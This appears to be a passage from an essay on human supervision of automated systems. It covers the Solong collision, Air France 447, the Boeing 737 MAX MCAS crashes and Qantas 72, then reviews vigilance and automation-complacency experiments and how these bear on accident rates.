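The collision between the Scot Carrier and the Karin Høj, also fatal, is closer to the judge's account of the Solong. MAIB's annual report for 2024 attributed that collision to "poor watchkeeping practices", in a passage reprinted in IIMS's *UK MAIB Annual Report 2024 published*. In the same passage, Moll put the Solong in a separate group of cases that he thought showed a need to rethink the watchkeeper's role. He was writing before the trial. If the judge is right that the captain simply kept no lookout for three-quarters of an hour, the distinction looks weaker. Poor watchkeeping and a badly designed job may both describe a bridge where one officer is alone for hours on a ship that steers itself.

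An alarm that detects danger would have been a more direct remedy than one that checks for a person. An anchored tanker dead ahead is about the easiest case for a radar alarm like the one nobody had set on the Polesie, because the tanker will not change course and make the prediction wrong. The rulings do not mention whether the Solong's radar had such an alarm set. In an anchorage with nine ships, it might have sounded for several of them, but it would have been right about the tanker. Another approach, now used in some cars, is to track the driver's eyes with cameras to try to measure attention itself.

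### An autopilot that could not avoid anything

The Solong's autopilot held the heading the crew had set and did not malfunction, but it had no means of avoiding a ship in its path. Once the captain stopped keeping watch, the ship had both unsupervised automation and an inattentive operator, so we cannot use the accident to judge which is worse.

The formula for the accident rate, *f* × (1 − *c*), helps to separate them. For an autopilot that only holds a heading, *f* is the rate at which obstacles appear in the ship's path, not the rate at which the equipment breaks down, because the autopilot avoids none of them. The supervisor has to catch every one, and on the Solong *c*, the share the supervisor catches, had fallen to zero.

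The Solong collision is a poor guide to the safety of machines built to avoid collisions, because the ship's autopilot only held a heading. Suppose an unsupervised ship meets an obstacle on its heading once every 100 hours. With an autopilot that only holds the heading, it would have a collision every 100 hours. With a machine that detects and avoids 99.9 per cent of obstacles, it would have one every 100,000 hours.

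The case is better evidence about supervision. Someone steering by hand must keep making small corrections and would find it hard to ignore the ship for 47 minutes. An autopilot makes such neglect easy, because the ship carries on smoothly without prompting anyone to check it. This fits Bainbridge's argument. The captain had 40 years at sea and, as far as the court knew, no previous significant incident. He had been off watch for eight hours before taking over, so tiredness is not an obvious explanation, although MAIB is still examining fatigue. But one accident cannot show how often watchkeepers lapse like this, because a lapse on an empty sea causes no accident and is not investigated.

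Evidence about vessels with no crew on board is only starting to appear. In September 2025 a 22-metre boat carrying wind farm workers collided with the X18, an uncrewed survey vessel less than five metres long. The X18 sank. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) gives no cause yet, but the investigators have considered how well the two vessels could see and communicate with each other. An uncrewed vessel may still have a supervisor ashore, so this case may also involve a person who was supposed to be watching.

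## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Solong's autopilot worked as designed until the collision, but its captain was probably not watching. In three airliner accidents, the automation failed while the crew was awake and trying to control the aircraft. On Air France flight 447, in 2009, the autopilot switched itself off over the Atlantic and left two pilots to fly with false speed readings. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, in 2018 and 2019, an automatic system kept pushing the nose down because of a false sensor reading, and the pilots did not stop it in time. All 574 people on the three aircraft died.

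### How the A330 handed over control

Flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. This account follows the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau. Shortly after 02:00 UTC, while the aircraft cruised on autopilot at 35,000 feet, the captain left the cockpit for his planned rest. The copilot at the controls had 807 hours on the A330, and the colleague who had just taken the captain's seat had 4,479.

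An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three independent speed readings, and its flight control computers normally use the middle one. If the readings are 275, 273 and 90 knots, the computers use 273 and reject the 90. This doesn't work when the same cause affects several probes at once. Air France 447 flew through ice crystals, which probably blocked the probes faster than their heaters could clear them. Two of the three readings dropped sharply within about two seconds, so the middle value dropped too.

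The autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05, and the automatic thrust control followed a few seconds later. In an Airbus, computers translate the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In their usual mode, normal law, they limit the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Normal law prevents a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. The loss of reliable speeds put flight 447 into alternate law, which has a stall warning but no limit on the angle of attack.

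The crew therefore lost the autopilot and stall protection at the same time, and the displays they needed to fly by hand were wrong for the same reason. The Health and Safety Laboratory's objection to counting an operator as an independent layer of protection applies here.

### Four minutes and 23 seconds

| Seconds after disconnection | Altitude in feet | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,000 | The copilot in the right seat takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up |
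| 5 | | The stall warning sounds briefly, then again |
| 11 | | His colleague says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 | About 37,000 | The left speed display becomes correct again |
| 46 | About 37,500 | The stall warning starts again and sounds continuously |
| About 60 | Near 38,000 | The other speed displays are correct too |
| 97 | About 35,000 | The captain returns, and the stall warning stops within seconds |
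| About 130 | Below 31,500 | The pilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning returns |
| 207 | About 10,000 | The aircraft is still stalled |
| 263 | 0 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The copilot's pull raised the nose to 11 degrees in about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. Engines can't sustain such a climb at that altitude, so the aircraft gained height by losing speed. If *v* is the starting speed, *h* the height gained and *g* gravitational acceleration, the speed afterwards is √(*v*² − 2*gh*). An A330 at Mach 0.8 and 35,000 feet flies at about 461 knots through the air. Even without the extra drag, a 3,000-foot climb made this way slows it by 80 knots, which the speed display would show as a drop of roughly 65. In cruise, the stall warning begins only about 40 knots below the normal displayed speed.

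The BEA simulated the first 50 seconds or so without the copilot's inputs. The aircraft would have rolled gradually, so somebody had to level the wings, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. The accident rate formula used so far, *f* × (1 − *c*), counts only the errors that a supervisor misses. Here the original failure was survivable, and the supervisor's response turned it into an accident. The formula therefore also needs a term for the harm that interventions cause.

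The investigators could explain why the copilot first pulled back on the stick, but not why he kept pulling. He was startled when the autopilot suddenly disconnected. The blocked probes also made his display show a false altitude loss of about 300 feet, which he may have tried to recover, and he had wanted to climb above the clouds for half an hour. He may also have feared flying too fast. One message on the crew's central warning screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum, and no message indicated that the speed readings were unreliable.

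His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The copilot lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop climbing, and his colleague went back to diagnosing the fault. On an Airbus, one pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with his sidestick, and at night in cloud neither could see the horizon.

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. They may not have registered it. In the 46 seconds before it began, an alarm for leaving the assigned altitude had sounded for a total of 34 seconds, and earlier stall warnings for only two. They may also have disbelieved it, as other crews with iced probes had. Meanwhile, the flight director had reappeared with a target climb rate of 1,400 feet per minute, so it showed a nose-up command when the pilots needed to lower the nose in response to the stall warning.

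The warning then stopped when the stall was at its worst. Angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work, so to avoid false warnings, the computers treated their readings as invalid when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. By the time the captain returned, the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, and the measured speeds had dropped below that limit. When the copilot later correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. Anyone judging by the sound alone could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall. BEA does not claim that the copilot reasoned this way, but it thinks the repeated starts and stops confused the captain, who had missed the beginning and had to work out what was wrong from two frightened colleagues.

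All three pilots had done an unreliable-speed exercise in a simulator in the preceding months. In that exercise the speed readings disagreed, but the pilots did not face the stream of messages that flight 447 produced. The copilots had trained for stalls at low altitude, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. Neither had practised flying by hand at cruising altitude, where the margins are narrow. Bainbridge had predicted 26 years earlier that operators of automated systems would have to take over in situations they had not practised.

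### The verdict on Air France and Airbus

The BEA's summary of the causes lists the blocked probes first, then the crew's inputs and failure to recognise the stall. The bureau does not assign blame, and the French courts that had to do so have reached opposite conclusions. In 2023 a lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It found that the companies had made mistakes but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash.

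On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. The court held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Prosecutors had asked the lower court to drop the charges but requested convictions in November 2025, according to Bir's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (2026).

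Air France was accused of not training crews for iced probes despite knowing the risk, and Airbus of not doing enough to warn airlines urgently or ensure that pilots were trained. Both companies said they would appeal, so the convictions may not be final, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). If the ruling stands, a manufacturer or airline will not be able to treat a crew's mistake as a separate cause when the equipment and training made that mistake likely.

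### How MCAS moved the nose

The A330's computers compared their speed readings and disconnected the autopilot when the readings no longer matched. Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function added to the 737 MAX, would act on a high reading from one sensor even if the sensor on the other side gave a different reading.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings, and these tend to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original version, which operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the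 trim switches on their control wheels. If the measured angle was still above the threshold five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

A sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore start the cycle repeatedly. Two switches between the pilots stopped the cycle permanently by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor, but they also disabled the electric trim that pilots used to undo the movement. The crew then had to move the stabiliser by hand.

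Three flights are known to have met this fault.

| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor reads too high by | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Crew's response to MCAS | Trims back several times, then uses the cutout switches | Trims back more than 20 times | Trims back twice, then uses the cutout switches |
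| Result | Lands safely | Crashes, 189 dead | Crashes, 157 dead |

On Lion Air 610, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots actively countered each movement until the last few, when their corrections fell short. They never used the switches that would have stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser.

In November 2018 the FAA ordered a flight manual revision that described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to set the stabiliser trim switches to cutout and leave them there. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them soon after the second MCAS movement. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling back to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder shows two brief uses of the electric trim, which works only with the switches in their normal position. Five seconds later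 MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft dived. It is hard to blame this accident on inattention or ignorance of the procedure, because the crew had identified the problem and knew the main step of the remedy. They probably turned the electric trim back on because they needed it to undo what MCAS had done.

### What the safety assessment assumed

Before certification, Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS operated when it should not. It rated the hazard "major", meaning that it could increase the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control. The two more serious ratings, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", would have imposed stricter design requirements. The lower rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement, act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

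Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions on all its models, not just the MAX. They were consistent with FAA guidance, which assumed that "the pilot will take immediate action" and that heavy control forces would therefore not last for any significant time.

Boeing tested only part of the hazard in a simulator. Engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, and the test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and watched the nose drop. Nobody simulated the faulty sensor that would cause this in service. On the real flights, the same sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the left and right speed and altitude readings disagreed. The shaker began at take-off, before the flaps were up and MCAS could operate, so the pilots were already dealing with what looked like several other problems when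 the stabiliser moved.

The movement may not have looked like a runaway either. Boeing had concluded that pilots would recognise *continuous* nose-down movement, but MCAS ran for nine or ten seconds, stopped, could be overridden with the pilot's trim switches, and started again after five seconds. This is more like a system that responds to the pilot but needs repeated correction than a motor that won't stop.

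After the flight 447 accident, the BEA listed five conditions that must hold before a designer can rely on pilots to deal with a sudden fault. In simplified form, these conditions also apply to the 737 MAX.

| Condition | Air France 447 | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| The signs interrupt whatever the crew is doing | The autopilot alarm was obvious, but the false speeds were not | The stick shaker was obvious, but it warned of a stall |
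| The signs are credible | Crews in similar events had doubted the stall warning | The stall warning was false |
| The crew can identify the problem quickly | No message named unreliable speeds | One bad sensor caused several alerts, with no indication of which to deal with first |
| The response is automatic through practice | The practice session had lacked the messages | The alerts did not prompt either accident crew to begin the stabiliser procedure at once |
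| Nothing suggests a different action | The flight director showed a nose-up command | The speed and altitude alerts had checklists of their own |

The assumption about pilots affects how reliable the machine has to be. Suppose, for illustration, that MCAS activates falsely once in a million flights. If pilots deal with 999 of every 1,000 such events, one flight in a billion will crash. If they deal with only one in three, as in the three known cases, one in 1.5 million will. Three flights are far too few to establish a rate, but any rate near one in three would have made the "major" rating untenable. An optimistic value for *c* allows a higher value for *f*, so a less reliable machine can pass the assessment because pilots are assumed, without testing, to handle its failures.

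The weakness in the method was already known. In 2002 a joint FAA and industry study reported that there was no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a given design. FAA research from 1996 had found that secondary warnings could hide the main failure. In 2019 the NTSB issued seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and to require systems that show crews which action to take first. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed". In the same statement, the NTSB said it had not analysed the pilots' actions. The recommendations also rest on preliminary accident reports, so they are better evidence about the certification process than about what each crew did wrong.

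Boeing responded to the first crash by developing new MCAS software with additional layers of protection, which directly reduces *f*. This change does not depend on pilots behaving differently, and Boeing could have made it before either crash.

### Crews that recovered

Other cases suggest that pilots can be useful when automation fails. Eight months before flight 447, another A330 crew faced false commands from the flight control computers. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began sending out false spikes in every measurement. The autopilot disconnected and the displays filled with warnings, most of them spurious. Two minutes later, the flight control computers reacted to spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down, even though the other two units were working normally, according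 to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011).

The aircraft twice pitched down without a command from the pilots (ATSB, 2009). The crew recovered both times, declared an emergency and diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia. They landed about an hour later, according to ATSB's *Aviation Occurrence Investigation AO-2008-070 Final, A333 In-flight upset*.

The pilots had to fly by hand, ignore many false alerts and decide where to land, without knowing whether the computers would pitch the aircraft down again. No procedure fully covers that combination, and Bainbridge thought people were well suited to this sort of problem-solving. The pilots also had advantages over the 737 MAX crews, because they were seven miles up and the pitch-downs did not return every few seconds.

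Even so, the pilots could not prevent the first injuries, because they could react only after the aircraft had dropped. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. In those first seconds, a fastened seat belt protected passengers better than any pilot could. At least 60 passengers were seated without their belts fastened at the first pitch-down, and the ATSB found that they were injured much more often and more severely.

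Many crews had dealt with iced probes before flight 447. BEA studied 13 other cases in which A330s and similar A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected each time. The false readings lasted up to three minutes and 20 seconds without a break, much longer than the 29 seconds on flight 447's left display. Nine aircraft gave stall warnings, but all 13 stayed within their safe limits. Apart from deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, and every crew eventually got the autopilot back.

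The pilots concentrated on flying, held the nose near its usual cruising attitude or descended a little, and waited for the speed readings to return. None of the recordings or accounts showed a crew carrying out the memorised steps of the unreliable-speed procedure, and four crews did not correctly identify the problem. An incident in 2003 came closer to disaster. Both pilots of an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM pulled up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The stall warning sounded several times. Unlike the crew of flight 447, they responded by pushing the nose down hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

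### What accident investigations leave out

None of these incidents killed anyone, and few people outside the industry heard of them. Investigators examine nearly every fatal airliner crash in depth, but when a crew copes with a fault, the only record may be a line in a technical log, so accident reports cannot show how often supervisors succeed. Suppose that 1,000 aircraft develop the same dangerous fault. Every crash report will describe a crew that failed, whether crews save 90 per cent of the aircraft and 100 crash, or save 99.9 per cent and one crashes.

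Unlike the crew of flight 447, the crews in the 13 cases and the 2003 incident all kept control. That makes 14 of 15 crews, or 93 per cent, which is close to the HSE planning figure of one failure in ten. The true share is probably higher, because BEA had to leave out several other known events on which it had too little information. Those crews must also have kept control, since a crash would have been impossible to overlook.

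The sample is small. If one crew in five lost control in such conditions, the chance that 13 crews in a row would keep control would be about 5 per cent. Eurocontrol's researchers could use radar to count ordinary cases for TCAS. To count them for faults like these, an airline would need to search its flight recordings for every autopilot disconnection, or put observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights.

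There is also a bias in the other direction. An event counts as a save only if the aircraft would have crashed without the crew. In BEA's simulation of flight 447, the pitch and altitude hardly changed when the pilot did nothing, so the 13 crews may have deserved credit mainly for not making matters worse. The emergency procedure consists largely of holding a known pitch and thrust until the speeds return. A computer could in principle do the same, since the instruments that sense pitch do not depend on the Pitot probes. An autopilot designed to carry on this way, instead of disconnecting, could achieve many of these saves without the human supervisor. It is harder to see one replacing the crew of Qantas 72, where the flight computers themselves caused the danger.

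How often crews handle a fault safely evidently depends as much on the fault as on the crew. Crews with iced probes nearly always coped, because the fault cleared by itself within minutes and gentle flying was enough in the meantime. Only one of the three crews that met a false MCAS activation survived. That fault persisted, began close to the ground, and required the pilots to find one particular remedy among several plausible ones. A single figure for pilot reliability would be misleading for both faults.

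When crews handle a fault without an accident, the fault can also stay in service. An AP investigation after the flight 447 crash found that Airbus had known of problems with that type of probe since at least 2002. Each crew that coped made the problem look more tolerable. The Lion Air captain who landed safely in October 2018 had used the right switches to turn the system off, turned it back on to check, and turned it off again. According to the NTSB, he then told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. These were side effects of the false sensor reading. The sensor was still reading 20 degrees too high on the aircraft's next flight, Lion Air 610.

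## Experiments on people who monitor machines

Accident reports leave out the cases in which people noticed a machine's failure in time. Experiments can count these cases because the researcher makes the machine fail for every participant and records who notices. Psychologists have run such tests since the 1940s, first with people watching a display for rare signals and later with people watching automation that sometimes failed.

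### How detection falls during a watch

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more submarines as their watch went on, although they were well trained and had every reason to try. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, described in Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white surface in equal steps, one per second. They had to report the rare occasions when it skipped a step.

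*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on tank crews, reports that accuracy on the clock test fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. The clock test was easy and most participants had nothing else to do, so difficulty and heavy workload cannot be the only reasons people miss signals.

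*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories. Participants detected between about 67 and 85 per cent of signals at the start, and between just over 50 and 75 per cent after 80 to 120 minutes. In the laboratory with the highest detection rates, missed signals rose from about 15 to 25 per cent, which in the accident formula means two-thirds more accidents. These participants had about 30 signals an hour to find, but the supervisor of a good autopilot may wait years for one, and people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer.

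The decline also depends on the display. When participants watched between 6 and 36 sources at once, some experiments found little or no decline over several hours, although participants missed signals throughout. Another experiment, with three displays, found a steeper decline than usual. Bainbridge's half-hour limit is therefore well supported for a dull display but does not apply directly to a ship's bridge or a busy road.

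Researchers still disagree about what changes during a watch. Observers may become worse at telling signals from other events, or more reluctant to report a signal they are unsure of. Signal detection theory separates the two by using false alarms as well as correct detections. If *H* is the share of signals reported and *F* is the share of other events reported by mistake, then:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

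*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A higher *d′* means the observer tells the events apart better, and a higher *c* means the observer is more reluctant to report. This *c* is not the catch rate in the accident formula. In the invented example below, detection falls from 80 to 65 per cent for three different reasons.

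| | Signals reported | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Observer becomes more reluctant to report | 65% | 1.8% | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Observer becomes worse at telling events apart | 65% | 5% | 2.03 | 0.63 |
| Observer pays no attention for 19% of the time | 65% | 4.1% | 2.13 | 0.68 |

The last two rows are almost the same, differing by about two false alarms over 200 events without a signal, which is too few for an experiment to tell them apart. *The vigilance decrement* gives this as one reason to doubt the many studies that reported a loss of sensitivity, because some of their observers may have stopped paying attention. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. An observer who is reluctant to report needs to know that false reports are acceptable, while one whose attention has wandered needs something to bring it back.

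### Missing the failures of a steady machine

Mackworth's participants had no machine to rely on. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment on automation complacency in which 24 adults used a simplified flight simulation with three tasks. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in several tanks, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected faults. They knew that the computer sometimes missed a fault and that they then had to correct it themselves. They had ten seconds to do so.

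Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. Half of the participants had a computer with constant reliability, which caught 14 of the faults in every block for some participants and nine for others. For the other half, the computer alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. After the fourth block, participants with the changing computer caught more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while those with a constant computer caught far fewer. In the final 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's fault detection. The constant group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

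Rare failures do not explain this result, because participants whose computer always missed seven faults in 16 did no better than those whose computer always missed two. The reaction times also rule out the possibility that the better group was trading speed for accuracy. Performance seems to have depended on whether the machine behaved consistently enough for people to get into the habit of relying on it.

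Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the fuller study, with 40 participants, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. The difference between constant and changing reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. But when monitoring the gauges was their only task, participants detected failures very well, whatever the computer's reliability. In this experiment people missed failures because they gave their attention to other work, which is sensible when the machine seems to be working well. Pilots and ships' officers nearly always have other work, but a driver supervising a car on an empty motorway may have none, and is more like Mackworth's participants.

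Even the more reliable computer in the experiment missed one fault in eight, a rate no airline would accept in an autopilot. The experiment shows how people divide their attention between tasks, but we can't use it to estimate how many errors they would catch from a machine that fails once in 10,000 hours.

### What airline pilots forget and what they think about

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator. The pilots' handling skills had mostly survived, though Bainbridge had expected such skills to fade. Most could still fly accurately with both the autopilot and the flight director off, although only two of the 16 said they even sometimes practised that way.

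The pilots' thinking skills had lasted less well. The researchers switched off the computer that normally navigates and asked them to use older radio beacons, which all had trained on but none still practised with. All but one could tune the equipment and reach the first beacon. They then lost track of what came next. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

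The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the warnings that would normally have pointed this out.

| | Faulty altimeter | Faulty heading indicator | All airspeed readings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Strayed from altitude or heading, or triggered the stall warning | 75% | 38% | 94% |

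Almost all the pilots noticed each failure, but 12 of the 16 followed the bad altimeter more than 300 feet away from their assigned altitude. These were all five who did not look at another altimeter and seven of the 11 who did. Counting only detections would have given these pilots a nearly perfect score, even though a pilot can notice a problem and diagnose it correctly but too late.

The airspeed failure resembled the one on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Fourteen lowered the nose when it first sounded, as the crew of flight 447 should have done, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots then set off the warning between four and 13 times before they solved the problem. The copilot was working for the researchers and offered no advice, so real two-person crews should do better.

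About every two minutes, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7 per cent when they flew without automatic help. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). With only 16 pilots, the true correlation with navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8. The correlations also do not show that wandering thoughts weakened the pilots' skills, since less skilled pilots may be more prone to wandering thoughts.

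An earlier experiment complicates the link between automation and drifting thoughts. Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, let 18 pilots choose between two levels of automation on an approach to New York. The pilots spent 56 per cent of their time thinking ahead about the flight at the higher level and 29 per cent at the lower, as designers hope. Unrelated thoughts were about equally common at both levels, but rose from 7 per cent when the pilots were off target to 21 per cent when they were on target. The autopilot was steering at both levels, so this does not contradict the contrast with flying by hand. It suggests that trouble brings attention back, as long as the pilot can tell there is trouble.

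Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can cover for the other. If each pilot's mind wandered 21 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two pilots' minds would wander at the same time 4 per cent of the time, and four pilots' minds 0.2 per cent of the time. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, recall an airliner crash at San Francisco in which none of the four pilots in the cockpit noticed the airspeed falling on an instrument in plain view. One accident is not enough to estimate how often such joint lapses happen, but pilots in the same cockpit share the same situation and distractions, so their lapses are unlikely to be independent.

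### Does more automation make failures worse?

A supervisor may also recover slowly because they have been watching instead of deciding. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave participants a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, did varying amounts of the work. When the system failed, participants who had understood their situation less well took longer to decide for themselves. The failures were obvious, so missed signals cannot explain the delay. Participants understood their situation least when the program did everything, which Endsley and Kiris attributed mainly to receiving information passively instead of actively working through it.

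*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As machines took over more of a job, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the machine failed. These losses were most likely when the machine chose what to do as well as analysing information. In the vehicles described earlier, an autopilot does both, while a radar display with a collision alarm only analyses information.

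Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then looked for the same trade-off with licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they report that more automation did not bring the predicted losses. Licensed operators are scarce, so such experiments are small and could miss a moderate effect. But the difference from the earlier results may also be real. Plant operators work as a crew, with alarms and written procedures, and they keep other tasks that tell them about the state of the plant. A student at a screen and a lone officer on a ship's bridge at night both have little of this support.

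The meta-analysis therefore supports a warning about design rather than a fixed law. It also concerns how much of the job the machine does, not how reliably the machine does it, and a designer can change either without changing the other.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Making drivers watch the road does not always stop them from hitting an obstacle that the automation fails to avoid. Victor and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. For 30 minutes on a test track, drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly, while reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. Telling drivers about the system's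 limits beforehand did not prevent these collisions.

The result shows that supervision can fail even when people are watching the road. These drivers saw the obstacle but apparently expected the car to deal with it, and realised too late that it would not. The setting may have affected the result, since a bag is less alarming than a car and people on a test track may assume that nobody would let them come to harm. With 76 drivers, the true share under these conditions could be from about 19 to 39 per cent. Car systems have improved since 2018, so drivers should meet such failures less often, but half an hour of faultless driving was enough to create the expectation that the car would cope.

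Drivers usually do better when the car asks them to take over. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 85 metres in that time. Averages ranged from under one second to almost 20 across experimental conditions. Drivers reacted sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment. Holding a phone or tablet slowed them down.

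These figures measure the time until a driver first brakes or steers, not the time until the driver is safely back in control, and a quick reaction may still be the wrong one. Drivers on the road also rarely have a practice takeover a few minutes earlier. A designer who allowed only the average of 2.7 seconds would leave a large share of drivers without enough time. Most of the drivers measured also had a warning, whereas the drivers on Victor's test track had to work out for themselves that they needed to act.

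### Which remedies work

Breaks are among the best-supported ways to maintain vigilance. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a half-hour rest. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of reactions. A ship with two qualified officers could rotate them, but a driver alone in a car has nobody to hand over to, so a break while the car is moving would leave it unsupervised.

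Telling people to concentrate does much less. Mackworth warned one group that an aircraft on a second display had entered a danger zone and that more signals were likely, but their performance did not change. Another group received a telephone message halfway through encouraging them to try harder, and they detected many more signals afterwards. Shalev calls the message motivating, whereas *The vigilance decrement* attributes the improvement to the interruption and reports that urging people to be attentive had no effect. Feedback on performance also helped, but it is difficult to provide outside a laboratory because somebody has to know about the failure that the supervisor missed. A machine that detected the failure could have raised the alarm at the time.

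*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of these experiments, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept what a decision aid recommends or to overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it. Among the 747 pilots, those who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better in the three failures than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures.

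Other kinds of training look more promising. People who first practise with frequent signals go on detecting more of them when signals become rare. In another experiment, participants trained over several hundred trials, until detection became automatic, and their performance did not decline during the watch. Both results come from simple laboratory tasks, but they fit what pilots told Eurocontrol about the value of unannounced RAs in the simulator.

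In the flight simulation, the person and computer together also caught more faults when the computer's reliability varied. The comparison was fair, because both groups' computers caught about 72 per cent of faults on average, but it does not justify weakening a good machine to keep its supervisor alert. A computer that alternates between the two levels of reliability misses 28 per cent of faults, and if its supervisor catches 80 per cent of those, 5.6 per cent get through. If the computer stays at the better level, the supervisor needs to catch only 55 per cent of the faults it misses to do as well. With a computer that is 99 per cent reliable, only 1 per cent get through even if nobody is watching. Harmless test failures could have a similar effect on supervisors without making the machine less reliable, as long as people respond to them as they would to real ones.

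Sharing the work between person and machine has produced mixed results. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested intermediate levels of automation to keep the operator involved. While everything worked, participants did best when the machine carried out the actions, but this made it harder for them to recover when the machine failed. Parasuraman and colleagues alternated between manual and automatic control every ten minutes. They found no lasting loss of skill on the return to manual control, but participants later reported noticing only 25 to 50 per cent of the small irregularities in the automated task.

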